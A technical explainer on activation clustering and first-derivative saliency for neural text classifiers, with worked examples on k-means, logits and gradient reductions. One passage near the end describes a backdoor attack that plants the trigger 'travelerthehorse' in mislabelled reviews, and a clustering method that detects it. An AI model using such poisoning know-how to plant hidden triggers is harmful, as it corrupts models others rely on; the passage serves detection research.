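# Activation clustering and first-derivative saliency for explaining neural text classifiers

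## Text classifiers, activations and gradients

Activation clustering and first-derivative saliency are methods for examining what a neural text classifier has learned. A text classifier assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed list, such as polite or impolite. Activation clustering groups texts by the values the network computes internally while processing them. First-derivative saliency scores each word in a single text by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in the numbers that represent that word. Both methods come from image recognition, and researchers began applying them to text around 2015 and 2016.

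Older classifiers had less need of such methods because they gave weights to features that a person could recognise, such as parts of speech or named entities. An analyst could look up which features had the largest weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, contrast this with neural networks, whose weights apply to long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning of their own.

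### From a request to a probability

A classifier that labels requests as polite or impolite first splits the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. The request "could you please help?" becomes five tokens, the four words and the question mark. Some networks use smaller units. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A rare word can therefore be split into several pieces, and an analyst who wants one score for the word has to combine the scores of its pieces.

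The classifier then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used 300 numbers per word, which turns the request into a table of 5 × 300 = 1,500 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so a network that has learned something about "president" can apply part of it to "Obama", an example from Tixier's *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2017). But words that appear in similar contexts can have opposite meanings. Kim started with embeddings that other researchers had computed from 100 billion words of Google News, and in these the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". After Kim trained them on movie reviews with sentiment labels, the nearest neighbour was "terrible".

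The network computes its hidden activations from the embeddings. Each hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for this text. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the text. If a layer has 300 units, its activations represent the request as a point in a 300-dimensional space, closer to some requests than to others.

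The last layer computes a weighted sum of activations for each class, called the logit, which is the class's raw score. Suppose the request gets a logit of 2.0 for polite and 0.5 for impolite. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 about 1.65, polite gets 7.39 / 9.04, or 82%, and impolite gets 18%. Some two-class networks instead have a single output and apply the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), to its logit x. Tixier shows that this is the same as a softmax whose second logit is always zero.

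The choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability matters, because the probability of "polite" rises both when the polite logit rises and when the impolite logit falls. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the raw score to generate artificial images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability merely by making the other classes less likely. The images they generated from probabilities were less striking.

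### Three architectures

The evidence on both methods comes from convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. These differ mainly in how they turn a table of embeddings, which grows with the text, into a fixed number of activations for the last layer.

A convolutional network (CNN) slides filters along the text. In Kim's design, a filter of width three has a weight for every number in three neighbouring embeddings. At each position, the network multiplies the weights w by the embeddings x, laid end to end, adds a constant b and applies a non-linear function f, which gives c = f(w · x + b). The request has three such positions: "could you please", "you please help" and "please help ?". Max-pooling then keeps only the largest of the three values and discards its position in the text, so each filter yields one activation however long the text is. Kim had 100 filters for each of the widths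 three, four and five, so 300 activations reached the last layer. An analyst can trace each activation back to the phrase that produced it, which makes the CNN the easiest of the three to inspect. However, a single filter can respond strongly to unrelated kinds of phrase. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) describes a filter in a network for business reviews whose high-scoring phrases fell into two unrelated families. Most resembled "also well worth", but 17% began with "go wrong", which in those reviews nearly always follows "can't" or "won't".

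A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the tokens in order and updates two vectors at each step, a cell state that serves as memory and a hidden state that it passes on. Three gates control the update, each a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current embedding and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f scales down the old memory, the input gate i scales the new candidate values c̃, and the sum becomes the new memory: c_t = f_t ∘ c_(t−1) + i_t ∘ c̃_t, where ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The output gate o determines how much of the memory enters the hidden state, h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t). After the question mark, the final hidden state represents the whole request and goes to the last layer. Tixier notes that in a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, a word's effect on the hidden state fades after a few steps. Bidirectional versions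 add a second pass from right to left. In all of these networks, an activation in the final hidden state may depend on every token that came before it, so it can't be traced to a single phrase.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, whose main operation is self-attention. It uses neither filters nor step-by-step memory. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update "help", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of all five tokens, scales the results, turns them into weights with a softmax, and computes the weighted sum of the five values. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Self-attention by itself does not account for word order, so the network adds a position vector to each embedding. Any two tokens can affect each other within one layer, whereas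 in a recurrent network a signal has to pass through all the tokens between them. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 transformer layers and represents each token with 768 numbers.

For classification, BERT puts a special marker in front of the text and feeds only the marker's final vector to the last layer. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning on labelled texts. The design is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast alternatives to large language models, describes it and reports Behrendt and colleagues' finding that the other tokens and the intermediate layers contain useful information that the marker's vector lacks. An analyst who clusters transformer activations therefore has to choose which layer and which tokens to use, and the choice can change the clusters.

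### What a gradient measures

Suppose that one of the 300 numbers in the embedding of "please" is 0.40 and that the polite logit is 2.00. Raising that number to 0.41 and leaving everything else unchanged raises the logit to 2.03. The logit has changed by 0.03 for a change of 0.01 in the input, a rate of 3. The derivative is the value that this rate approaches as the change in the input approaches zero, and the gradient is the list of derivatives for all the input numbers. A positive derivative means that a small increase in the number raises the logit, and a negative one means that it lowers the logit.

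Training uses backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the output to find how the error depends on each weight. To explain a prediction, the analyst keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to find how a class score depends on the input. A single backward pass gives all the derivatives, so there is no need to run the network 1,500 times.

In a linear classifier, the derivative for an input is its weight, which is the same for every text. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient describes the slope only at one particular text. Simonyan and colleagues treat the gradient as the best linear approximation of the network near the input. This works fairly well for images, since a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. It suits text less well because words are discrete. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "please" to "kindly", and the shifted embedding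 in the example above most likely belongs to no word. Deleting "please" is a large change, so the slope may predict its effect badly.

Li and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network on movie reviews and gave it the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The network correctly rated it very negative, but the gradients were large only for the words of the second clause. The network classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive with high confidence, so the negative rating must have come from the first clause, where the gradients were small. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for strongly non-linear cases.

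### Two questions, both from image recognition

An analyst who wants to know which texts a network treats alike needs a dataset, because the question is about the network as a whole. The analyst runs many requests through the network, records the activations and looks for requests with similar ones. "Could you please help?" might be grouped with "would you mind having a look?", although the two share only the word "you". To find out which words one prediction is sensitive to, the analyst needs only the gradient at that text. Jacovi and colleagues call these two aims model interpretability and prediction interpretability. A cluster does not explain why a particular request got its label. Word scores are usually displayed as a heat map, with darker shades for higher scores, but a heat map of one request does not show whether the network handles other requests in the same way.

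The method for the first question comes from Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They picked a single unit in an image network, computed its activation on about 10 million image regions, and displayed the regions with the highest activations. Some units responded to people or printed text, others to dot patterns or shiny reflections. In the same year, Simonyan and colleagues introduced the method for the second question, ranking the pixels of a photograph by the size of the derivative of the class score. Li and colleagues adapted this method to text, where the basic unit is the word. Each word is a vector, so it has many derivatives, whereas a grey pixel has one. A year later, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, applied both methods to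 one convolutional network for requests much like the one above.

### Plausible against faithful, represented against used

A heat map that shades "please" darkly looks right to English speakers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision.

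Asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing highlighted words with the words that human annotators consider important cannot establish it either, since the annotators' choices reflect what the model ought to do. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

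Clustering raises a related problem, because a network can represent a pattern without using it. A network represents a pattern when its activations differ according to whether the pattern is present, and uses it when the prediction depends on that difference. Max-pooling produces many activations for patterns that the network represents but doesn't use, because each filter has to pass on its highest value even if nothing in the text matches it. Jacovi and colleagues show a favourable product review in which a filter that counts towards the negative class passed on its value for the phrase "looking and offers".

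To find out how common this is, Jacovi and colleagues took a network for movie reviews and assigned each filter to the class for which it had the largest weight. For each filter, they found the lowest threshold above which its class matched the network's prediction at least 75% of the time, and set every pooled value below that threshold to zero. This removed roughly 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its activations without harming the results. Because accuracy is an average over many reviews, some individual predictions may have changed and cancelled out. Still, a list of the phrases behind every pooled value, offered as reasons for the label, would include many that the network could do without.

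## Clustering hidden activations step by step

Researchers use the name activation clustering for two procedures. One lists, for each hidden unit, the texts that produce its highest activations. The other groups texts that have similar activations across all the units. A text can appear in many lists or in none under the first procedure, but the second puts every text in exactly one group.

### One unit at a time

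Girshick and colleagues ranked image regions held out from training by how strongly they activated a unit, dropped any that overlapped a higher-scoring region, and looked at the top 16. They chose not to average the regions because an average would hide the different things one unit can respond to. One of their units responded strongly to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

Aubakirova and Bansal applied this to text. Their network had 75 filters for each of three widths, or 225 units in all. They recorded which requests produced each unit's highest activations, then read by hand the requests that came up most often for each unit. One unit responded to requests with "would you" or "could you" and also to requests such as "can you delete it again, please?". Aubakirova and Bansal interpret the second kind as a pattern with a gap, "can you ... please". However, their widest filter covered five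 tokens, and the stretch from "can" to "please" is at least six tokens long, so the activation must have come from a shorter part of the request. An analyst can identify that part by recording the phrase that produced each maximum along with the full text.

For this procedure, the analyst only has to choose a dataset, which can change the apparent meaning of a unit, and decide how many texts to read. The scale of the unit's activations doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the texts in the same order. The analyst also never has to compare two texts directly.

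### All units at once

*Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models* (Karlekar, Niu and Bansal, 2018) applies the second procedure to interview transcripts from dementia patients and healthy controls. The procedure treats the n activations of a text as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space and groups the points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. *SafeCity* (Karlekar and Bansal, 2018) applies the same procedure to personal reports of sexual harassment.

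Both papers cite Girshick and colleagues for the method, although the unit-by-unit procedure in that work does not use k-means. This may be why the two procedures have the same name. Karlekar and colleagues describe the result as groups of inputs that "maximally activate similar neurons", but k-means compares all the coordinates, including those with low values. Two texts can therefore end up in the same cluster mainly because most units are inactive for both.

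K-means looks for the division of the texts into k clusters that minimises the within-cluster sum of squares:

J = Σ_j Σ_(x in C_j) ‖x − μ_j‖²

Here C_j is the j-th cluster, μ_j is its centre (the mean of its members), and ‖x − μ_j‖² is the squared distance between a text and that centre, which is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and alternates between two steps:

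1. Assign each text to the cluster with the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the texts now in its cluster.

Neither step can increase J. The first moves a text to another cluster only if that cluster's centre is closer, and the second sets each centre to the mean of its cluster, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the members. A set of texts can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the algorithm eventually reaches a division that no longer changes, though it doesn't always have the lowest possible J.

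Suppose a layer has two units and four texts produce these activations in it: (0, 0) for text A, (0, 1) for B, (10, 0) for C and (10, 1) for D. With k = 2 and A and C as the starting centres, B joins A and D joins C. The centres move to (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.5), no text changes clusters, and the algorithm stops. Every text is 0.5 from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is J = 4 × 0.5² = 1.

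If the algorithm starts from A and B instead, C joins A, because its squared distance to A is 100 and its squared distance to B is 101. D joins B. The centres move to (5, 0) and (5, 1), every text is 5 from its centre, and the algorithm stops at J = 100. Analysts therefore run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J. It also helps to spread out the first centres, and a common rule does this by picking a text as each new centre with probability proportional to the text's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If A is the first centre, this rule picks B as the second with probability 1/202.

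Suppose the network's output depends only on the second unit, so that A and C get one label and B and D the other. The division with J = 1 puts one text of each label in each cluster. The division with J = 100 matches the network's decision, but k-means does not return it if it finds the division with J = 1. An analyst would then see two tight clusters, far apart, that have nothing to do with the prediction. In a real network, the first unit might vary with the length or topic of a text, and the last layer might not use that unit.

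Multiplying each activation by its unit's weight in the last layer can correct this. A logit is a weighted sum, so this product is exactly what the unit adds to the logit. If the two weights are 0 and 1, the four points become (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The division that matches the decision now has J = 0 and the other has J = 1, so minimizing J, as k-means does, selects the relevant one. In a two-class network with two logits, each activation is multiplied by the difference between the unit's weights for the two classes, because the difference between the logits determines the predicted class.

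### What the analyst has to decide

Neither of the two studies that used k-means reports the layer, scaling, distance measure or number of clusters. Readers therefore can't reproduce the clusters from the published descriptions or check how much they depend on these settings.

The first step is to choose a layer. The last hidden layer is the natural choice for explaining predictions, because it is the only one where each unit has a single weight for each class. An activation in an earlier layer affects the output through further non-linear steps, so its effect can change from one text to another. But earlier layers may contain information that later ones discard, which matters when studying what the network represents. Girshick and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer of their network, where each unit still corresponded to a definite patch of the image, although two more hidden layers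 followed it. In a simple text CNN, the max-pooled layer is the last hidden layer, so each unit has a single weight for each class, and each value still comes from one phrase.

Transformers complicate the choice of activations because the analyst can take them from inside each layer as well as from its output. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) surveys work on the feed-forward networks, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters but had received less study than self-attention. As with activation clustering, some of the surveyed methods examine individual neurons and others examine all the neurons in a layer together.

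Examining single units makes it easy to connect a pattern to the prediction, at least in the last layer. However, reading a list for each of 300 units takes a long time, and a pattern spread over several units may not show clearly in any of them. Clustering whole activation vectors can find such a pattern, but the analyst then has to work out which units distinguish the cluster, for instance by comparing its centre with the dataset average. More recent methods, such as sparse autoencoders, search for meaningful directions in the activation space instead.

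The analyst also needs one vector per text, even though texts differ in length. A CNN with max-pooling already provides one, and so does the final hidden state of an LSTM. For a transformer, the analyst can use the vector of the classification token or combine the vectors of all the tokens, either by averaging them or taking the maximum for each unit. Suppose a unit has activation 5 for "please" and 0 for every other token. If "please" occurs once, the average is 1 in a text of five tokens and 0.1 in a text of fifty, while the maximum is 5 in both. Averaging therefore weakens a cue that is rare in a long text. Taking the maximum avoids this but loses how often the cue occurs. The analyst can also cluster the token vectors directly, but this groups words in context rather than texts.

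Scaling matters because units with a large spread dominate squared distances, as the first unit did in the example. The usual remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This turns the four points into (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and both divisions then have J = 4. The irrelevant unit no longer has an advantage, but neither does the relevant one, so the result depends on the starting centres. Standardisation also inflates units that hardly vary, including ones that contain only noise. Scaling by output weights avoids this, but it restricts the analysis to the last layer and would hide any pattern that the network represents but does not use.

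Real transformers come close to the four-text example. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) is a study of the token vectors of BERT and three other language models, each with 768 dimensions. In the later layers, between one and five dimensions determined most of the differences in similarity between tokens. When the authors removed a single dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. They also set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the similarities were not the ones that affected the predictions most, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. The dominant dimensions varied strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. After standardisation, the similarities agreed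 better with human judgements of word meaning.

These were general language models, not classifiers trained on labelled texts, so a particular classifier may have no such dimensions. The analyst can easily check by computing the variance of each unit and repeating the clustering without the few units that vary most.

K-means uses squared Euclidean distance, which partly settles the choice of distance. The main alternative is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) have the maximum cosine similarity of 1, even though they are almost 13 units apart. Ignoring length is useful if a text with a faint pattern should count as similar to one with a strong pattern. To use cosine similarity with k-means, the analyst first divides each vector by its length, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals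 2 minus twice their cosine. However, a large constant offset in one dimension pushes all the cosines towards 1, although it cancels out when k-means subtracts one unscaled vector from another. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08.

Minimising J can't determine the number of clusters, k, because J reaches zero when every text has its own cluster. Some analysts plot J against k and look for the point after which adding clusters reduces J only slightly. Others use the silhouette score. For each text, a is the average distance to the other texts in its cluster, b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, and the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the text lies between two clusters. Hierarchical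 clustering produces a nested series of groupings, so analysts can choose k afterwards. All of these methods rely on the geometry of the points and don't measure whether the clusters are relevant to the classifier's output. In the four-text example, dividing the texts by the unit that has no effect on the output gives a silhouette score of about 0.90, which would normally count as excellent.

K-means also returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any, as a security method with the same name as activation clustering shows. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe a way to find training examples that an attacker has planted. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive movie reviews, labelled these as negative, and trained a CNN that then misclassified positive reviews with the signature.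 Their method takes the last hidden layer's activations for one class at a time, reduces them to ten dimensions and runs k-means with k = 2. In the poisoned class it separated the planted reviews perfectly, with a silhouette score of 0.30. In a clean version of the same class it still produced two clusters, with 56% and 44% of the reviews and a score of 0.07. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that poisoned and clean examples may not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in an image. An analyst using the backdoor method can check the result by retraining the network without the suspicious examples and seeing which label the new network gives them. The method looks for one specific kind of cluster, whereas an analyst who clusters texts to explain a classifier doesn't know in advance what the clusters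 should be.

Finally, someone has to name the clusters. Karlekar and Bansal did so by reading examples, which can reveal themes that no one thought to look for, such as the place where an incident happened. But a reader can find a common theme in almost any handful of texts, and the theme may fit texts in other clusters just as well. To test a name, a second reader who sees only that name could try to pick out the cluster's members from a mixture of texts.

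Karlekar and colleagues also tried an automatic approach, calculating each part-of-speech tag's share of all the tags in a cluster. This is easy to repeat, but it misses anything that the tags don't record, such as the topic. A tag also helps to characterise a cluster only if its share differs from that in the rest of the data. In one cluster of healthy speakers describing a picture, the most common tags were nouns, at 15%, and determiners such as "the", at 13%, but these would probably be common in any description of a picture. Chen and colleagues, who summarised clusters by topic words, dealt with the same problem by first excluding the most common topics in the whole dataset.

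### What a max-pooled unit detects

A single unit can also be hard to interpret. Max-pooling keeps only a filter's highest score, so a high activation shows that at least one phrase in the text matched the filter, but not how many did.

Jacovi and colleagues examined what counts as a match by splitting a phrase's score into one score per word. A filter of width three has separate weights for each position, so the score is a sum, w · x = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + w₃ · x₃. The split is exact because a single convolutional layer only multiplies and adds before it applies the non-linear function. LSTMs and transformers don't allow this exact split because they combine words in non-linear ways.

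In a network for reviews of electronic products, one filter gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, the sum of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62 for the three words. The phrase "isolation proves invaluable" got 5.61, of which 4.19 came from the last word. "Works as good" got 5.44 from three moderate scores of 1.91, 1.45 and 2.08. The filter passes only the total to the last layer, so any combination of words that adds up to a high score has the same effect. This is why one filter can respond to several kinds of phrase.

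Most of the possible high-scoring combinations never occur. Choosing the best word for each position of this filter gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0. Across the filters in this network, the best phrases in the actual reviews scored about 30% less than the best conceivable ones. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this difference by inserting odd phrases that push a filter beyond its normal range. The top-activating examples therefore reflect both the filter and the phrases that people happen to write.

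Jacovi and colleagues clustered each filter's phrases to separate the different kinds. They took the phrases that scored above the filter's threshold, represented each by its word scores, and grouped them with Mean Shift, which doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. In the business-review filter that responded to both phrases like "also well worth" and phrases beginning with "go wrong", the average scores of the three words were 0.75, 1.97 and 2.79 for the first kind and 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12 for the second. Most of the score came from the last word in the first kind and from the first two words in the second.

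A short list of top phrases can miss one of the kinds. Among the examples that Jacovi and colleagues give for this filter, the three phrases with the highest totals (10.01, 9.93 and 9.92) all resemble "also well worth". "Go wrong bringing" comes next with 9.90. An analyst who read only the top three would conclude that the filter detects intensified praise.

Even a complete list of high-scoring phrases leaves out the words that lower a filter's score. Jacovi and colleagues looked for these words by searching for low-scoring phrases that differed from each high-scoring phrase by a single word. In the network for electronics reviews, one filter gave "is surprisingly good" a total of 9.42 and "is not good" only 1.70, because "not" scores −3.40 in the second position. This filter therefore responds partly to the absence of "not".

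## Computing first-derivative saliency

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum, so its score splits exactly into one part per word. Because a whole network does not compute a weighted sum of its embeddings, first-derivative saliency approximates the network with one near a particular text and scores each word by the size of that word's weights.

### From a tangent to word scores

Let e be the embeddings of a text, laid end to end, and let S(e) be the network's score for a class. Li and colleagues derive the method from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent:

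S(e) ≈ w · e + b

The vector w is the gradient of S at the given text, and b is the constant that makes the two sides equal there. If the embeddings change by a small amount δ, the score changes by about w · δ. In the earlier example, one number in the embedding of "please" was 0.40, and the polite logit had a slope of 3 with respect to it. The tangent predicts that lowering this number to zero would lower the logit by 1.2, though the network may curve away from the tangent over that distance.

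Li and colleagues define saliency as |w|, the absolute value of each derivative. They interpret it both as how sensitive the decision is to one dimension of the embedding and as how much that dimension contributes to the decision. Only the sensitivity interpretation follows from the expansion. Even in a linear classifier, where the tangent is exact, an input contributes its weight times its value, so an input of zero contributes nothing however large its weight. Tixier interprets the scores more cautiously, describing the most salient words as those that need to change least to change the class score most.

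The computation has four steps:

1. Run the text through the trained network, with dropout and any other randomness used in training switched off.
2. Choose one number from the output to explain, such as the logit of a class.
3. Run one backward pass from that number to the embeddings, which gives 300 derivatives per token if the embeddings have 300 dimensions.
4. Reduce each token's derivatives to a single number, and combine the numbers of word pieces that belong to the same word.

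*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes this procedure with the logit of the correct label in step 2 and the length of the gradient vector in step 4. Step 3 requires a separate gradient for each position in the text. The gradient for a word's entry in the embedding table would combine the contributions from all its occurrences, so two uses of "please" would share one score.

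The backward pass also gives derivatives for quantities inside the network. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, studied a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three sentences that called for three different labels. The network's attention, which aligns the words of the two sentences, looked much the same each time, but the derivatives of the decision score with respect to the alignment values differed. When the other sentence had the kid taking a nap, the derivatives were large for the alignment between "is playing" and "taking a nap". The examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate how gradients can add to a display of activations by showing how the output depends on them.

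### Which class and which score

Li and colleagues explain the score of the correct label. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) and Ding and Koehn's *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) explain the model's top prediction instead. The choice matters only when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a polite request as impolite, the gradient of the "polite" score describes a label the classifier did not choose. To explain the mistake, the analyst needs the "impolite" score or the difference between the two scores. For unlabelled texts, the predicted class is the only option.

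A heat map for a single logit can highlight words that do not affect the predicted probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the polite logit has a slope of 3 with respect to a number in the embedding of "please", the impolite logit has a slope of −1, and neither depends on "help". Now take a number h from the embedding of "help" and add 10h to both logits. Each logit has a slope of 10 with respect to h, so "help" dominates the heat map for either class, but the probabilities are unchanged.

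Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument for any function added to every logit. They conclude that the gradient of an individual logit may reveal nothing about how a network tells classes apart. They argue that such gradients still usually look sensible because the logits also form an implicit model of what inputs from each class look like. In their experiments on image classifiers, training this implicit model to match the data better made gradients more explanatory, and making the match worse made them less so. A sensible-looking heat map could therefore reflect what is typical of a class, including features shared with other classes.

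*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a standard image classifier that was deliberately altered without changing its probabilities. Heat maps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the image for almost any class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two ordinary training runs could, in theory, also produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

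Using the difference between two logits avoids the problem, since anything added to both cancels out. So does using the probability. With two classes, the two choices are closely related:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of the logit difference

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word in a text, so both choices rank the words alike, but it varies between texts. It is about 0.15 for the request with an 82% probability of being polite, but about 0.001 for one with a probability of 99.9%. On a shared colour scale, the second request would look as if none of its words mattered. Logit differences are therefore better for comparing texts. If the network has a single output with a sigmoid, its logit is already the difference, because the other logit is fixed at zero. With three or more classes, the analyst has to pick a rival class for the difference, while the gradient of a probability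 compares the class with a weighted average of all the classes.

Li and colleagues define saliency using the derivative of the class score, but they describe their heat maps as showing derivatives of the loss, the error that training minimises. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and its derivative is the derivative of p divided by −p. Since p is the same for every word in a text, the absolute values rank the words exactly as derivatives of p would, so the objection to single logits does not apply to these heat maps.

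Practical tests do not settle whether to use logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested gradient methods on image classifiers and found that they located the relevant region better with logits, although their performance fluctuated considerably.

### Reducing a gradient to one number

Several common methods reduce a word's derivatives to one number, and each estimates the effect of a different change to the embedding. Suppose word A has gradient (0.3, −0.4) and embedding (1, 0.5), while word B has gradient (0.2, 0.2) and embedding (2, 1).

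| Reduction | What it estimates, up to a constant factor | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | Largest change in the score from moving the embedding a fixed distance | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| L1 norm | Largest change from moving every number by a fixed amount, up or down | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Mean | Change from raising every number by the same amount | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | Drop in the score from replacing the embedding with zeros | 0.10 | 0.60 |

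The L2 norm is the length of the gradient vector, which is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50 for A and √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 for B. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values. Word A ranks first by both norms, but B ranks first by the mean because A's two derivatives nearly cancel. Gradient times input is 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 for A and 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for B, so B ranks first again. The network and its gradients are the same in every row.

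The L2 norm and gradient times input can also disagree in practice. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a movie-review sentence in which "eastwood" got the highest score of any token by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with a label could have cited this sentence as evidence for or against the idea, depending on the method. The methods disagree partly because a norm is never negative, so a word with a high norm may support the label or oppose it, whereas the lowest score by gradient times input marks the strongest opposition.

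Ding and Koehn rejected norms because a norm can't show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. They studied language models, which predict the next word, and gave the example "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", followed by "are". The plural "companies" supports "are", while the singular names "U.S." and "Europe" favour "is". A norm can mark all three as important but can't separate them. A formula in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) loses the same information by taking the absolute value of gradient times input. The plain mean keeps a sign, but it is hard to justify because the dimensions of an embedding have no common direction, so raising all 300 numbers together does not make a word more positive or more polite.

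Gradient times input has a clearer rationale. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how much the output changes when the input is set to zero. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) derive it differently in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, representing a word as a vector with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, so the score approximates the effect of removing the word.

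Wallace and colleagues also took positive movie reviews containing "great", replaced it with a word such as "awesome" and put "terribly" in front. In the 66 resulting reviews, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 by gradient times input, where 1 is the most negative word, even though a reader would probably take it as strengthening the praise. When they removed each word in turn and measured the change in the network's confidence, "terribly" still had an average rank of 1.68. Its low score therefore seems to reflect mainly how the network's confidence responds to the word, and may not be an error introduced by the tangent approximation.

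Gradient times input has the weakness that it depends on where zero lies in the embedding space. Suppose a programmer adds (2, −2) to every embedding and adjusts the constants in the next layer so that the network's outputs stay the same. The gradients do not change, so both norms stay the same too. But the embedding of A is now (3, −1.5), which gives a score of 1.5, and that of B is (4, −1), which gives 0.6. The ranking has reversed, although the classifier treats every text as before. In BERT, the score also depends on whether the analyst multiplies the gradient by the word embedding alone or by its sum with the position vector.

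No reduction has become standard. According to Bastings and colleagues, earlier studies of text had used the L1 norm, the L2 norm, the mean and gradient times input. *GlobEnc* (2022) multiplies the gradient and embedding entry by entry, then takes the L2 norm of the products. This gives A a score of 0.36 and B a score of 0.45, so B still ranks first, but the sign is lost. Tests of accuracy have also given conflicting results. The dot product did better than the L2 norm in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), whereas *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) chose the L2 norm for BERT because of the results of Bastings and colleagues.

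Some analysts also normalise the scores. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) divides each word's L1 norm by the total for the sentence. If A and B were the whole text, A would get 64% and B 36%. Normalising removes differences in scale between texts, including those caused by the factor p(1 − p), but it hides when every gradient in a text is close to zero.

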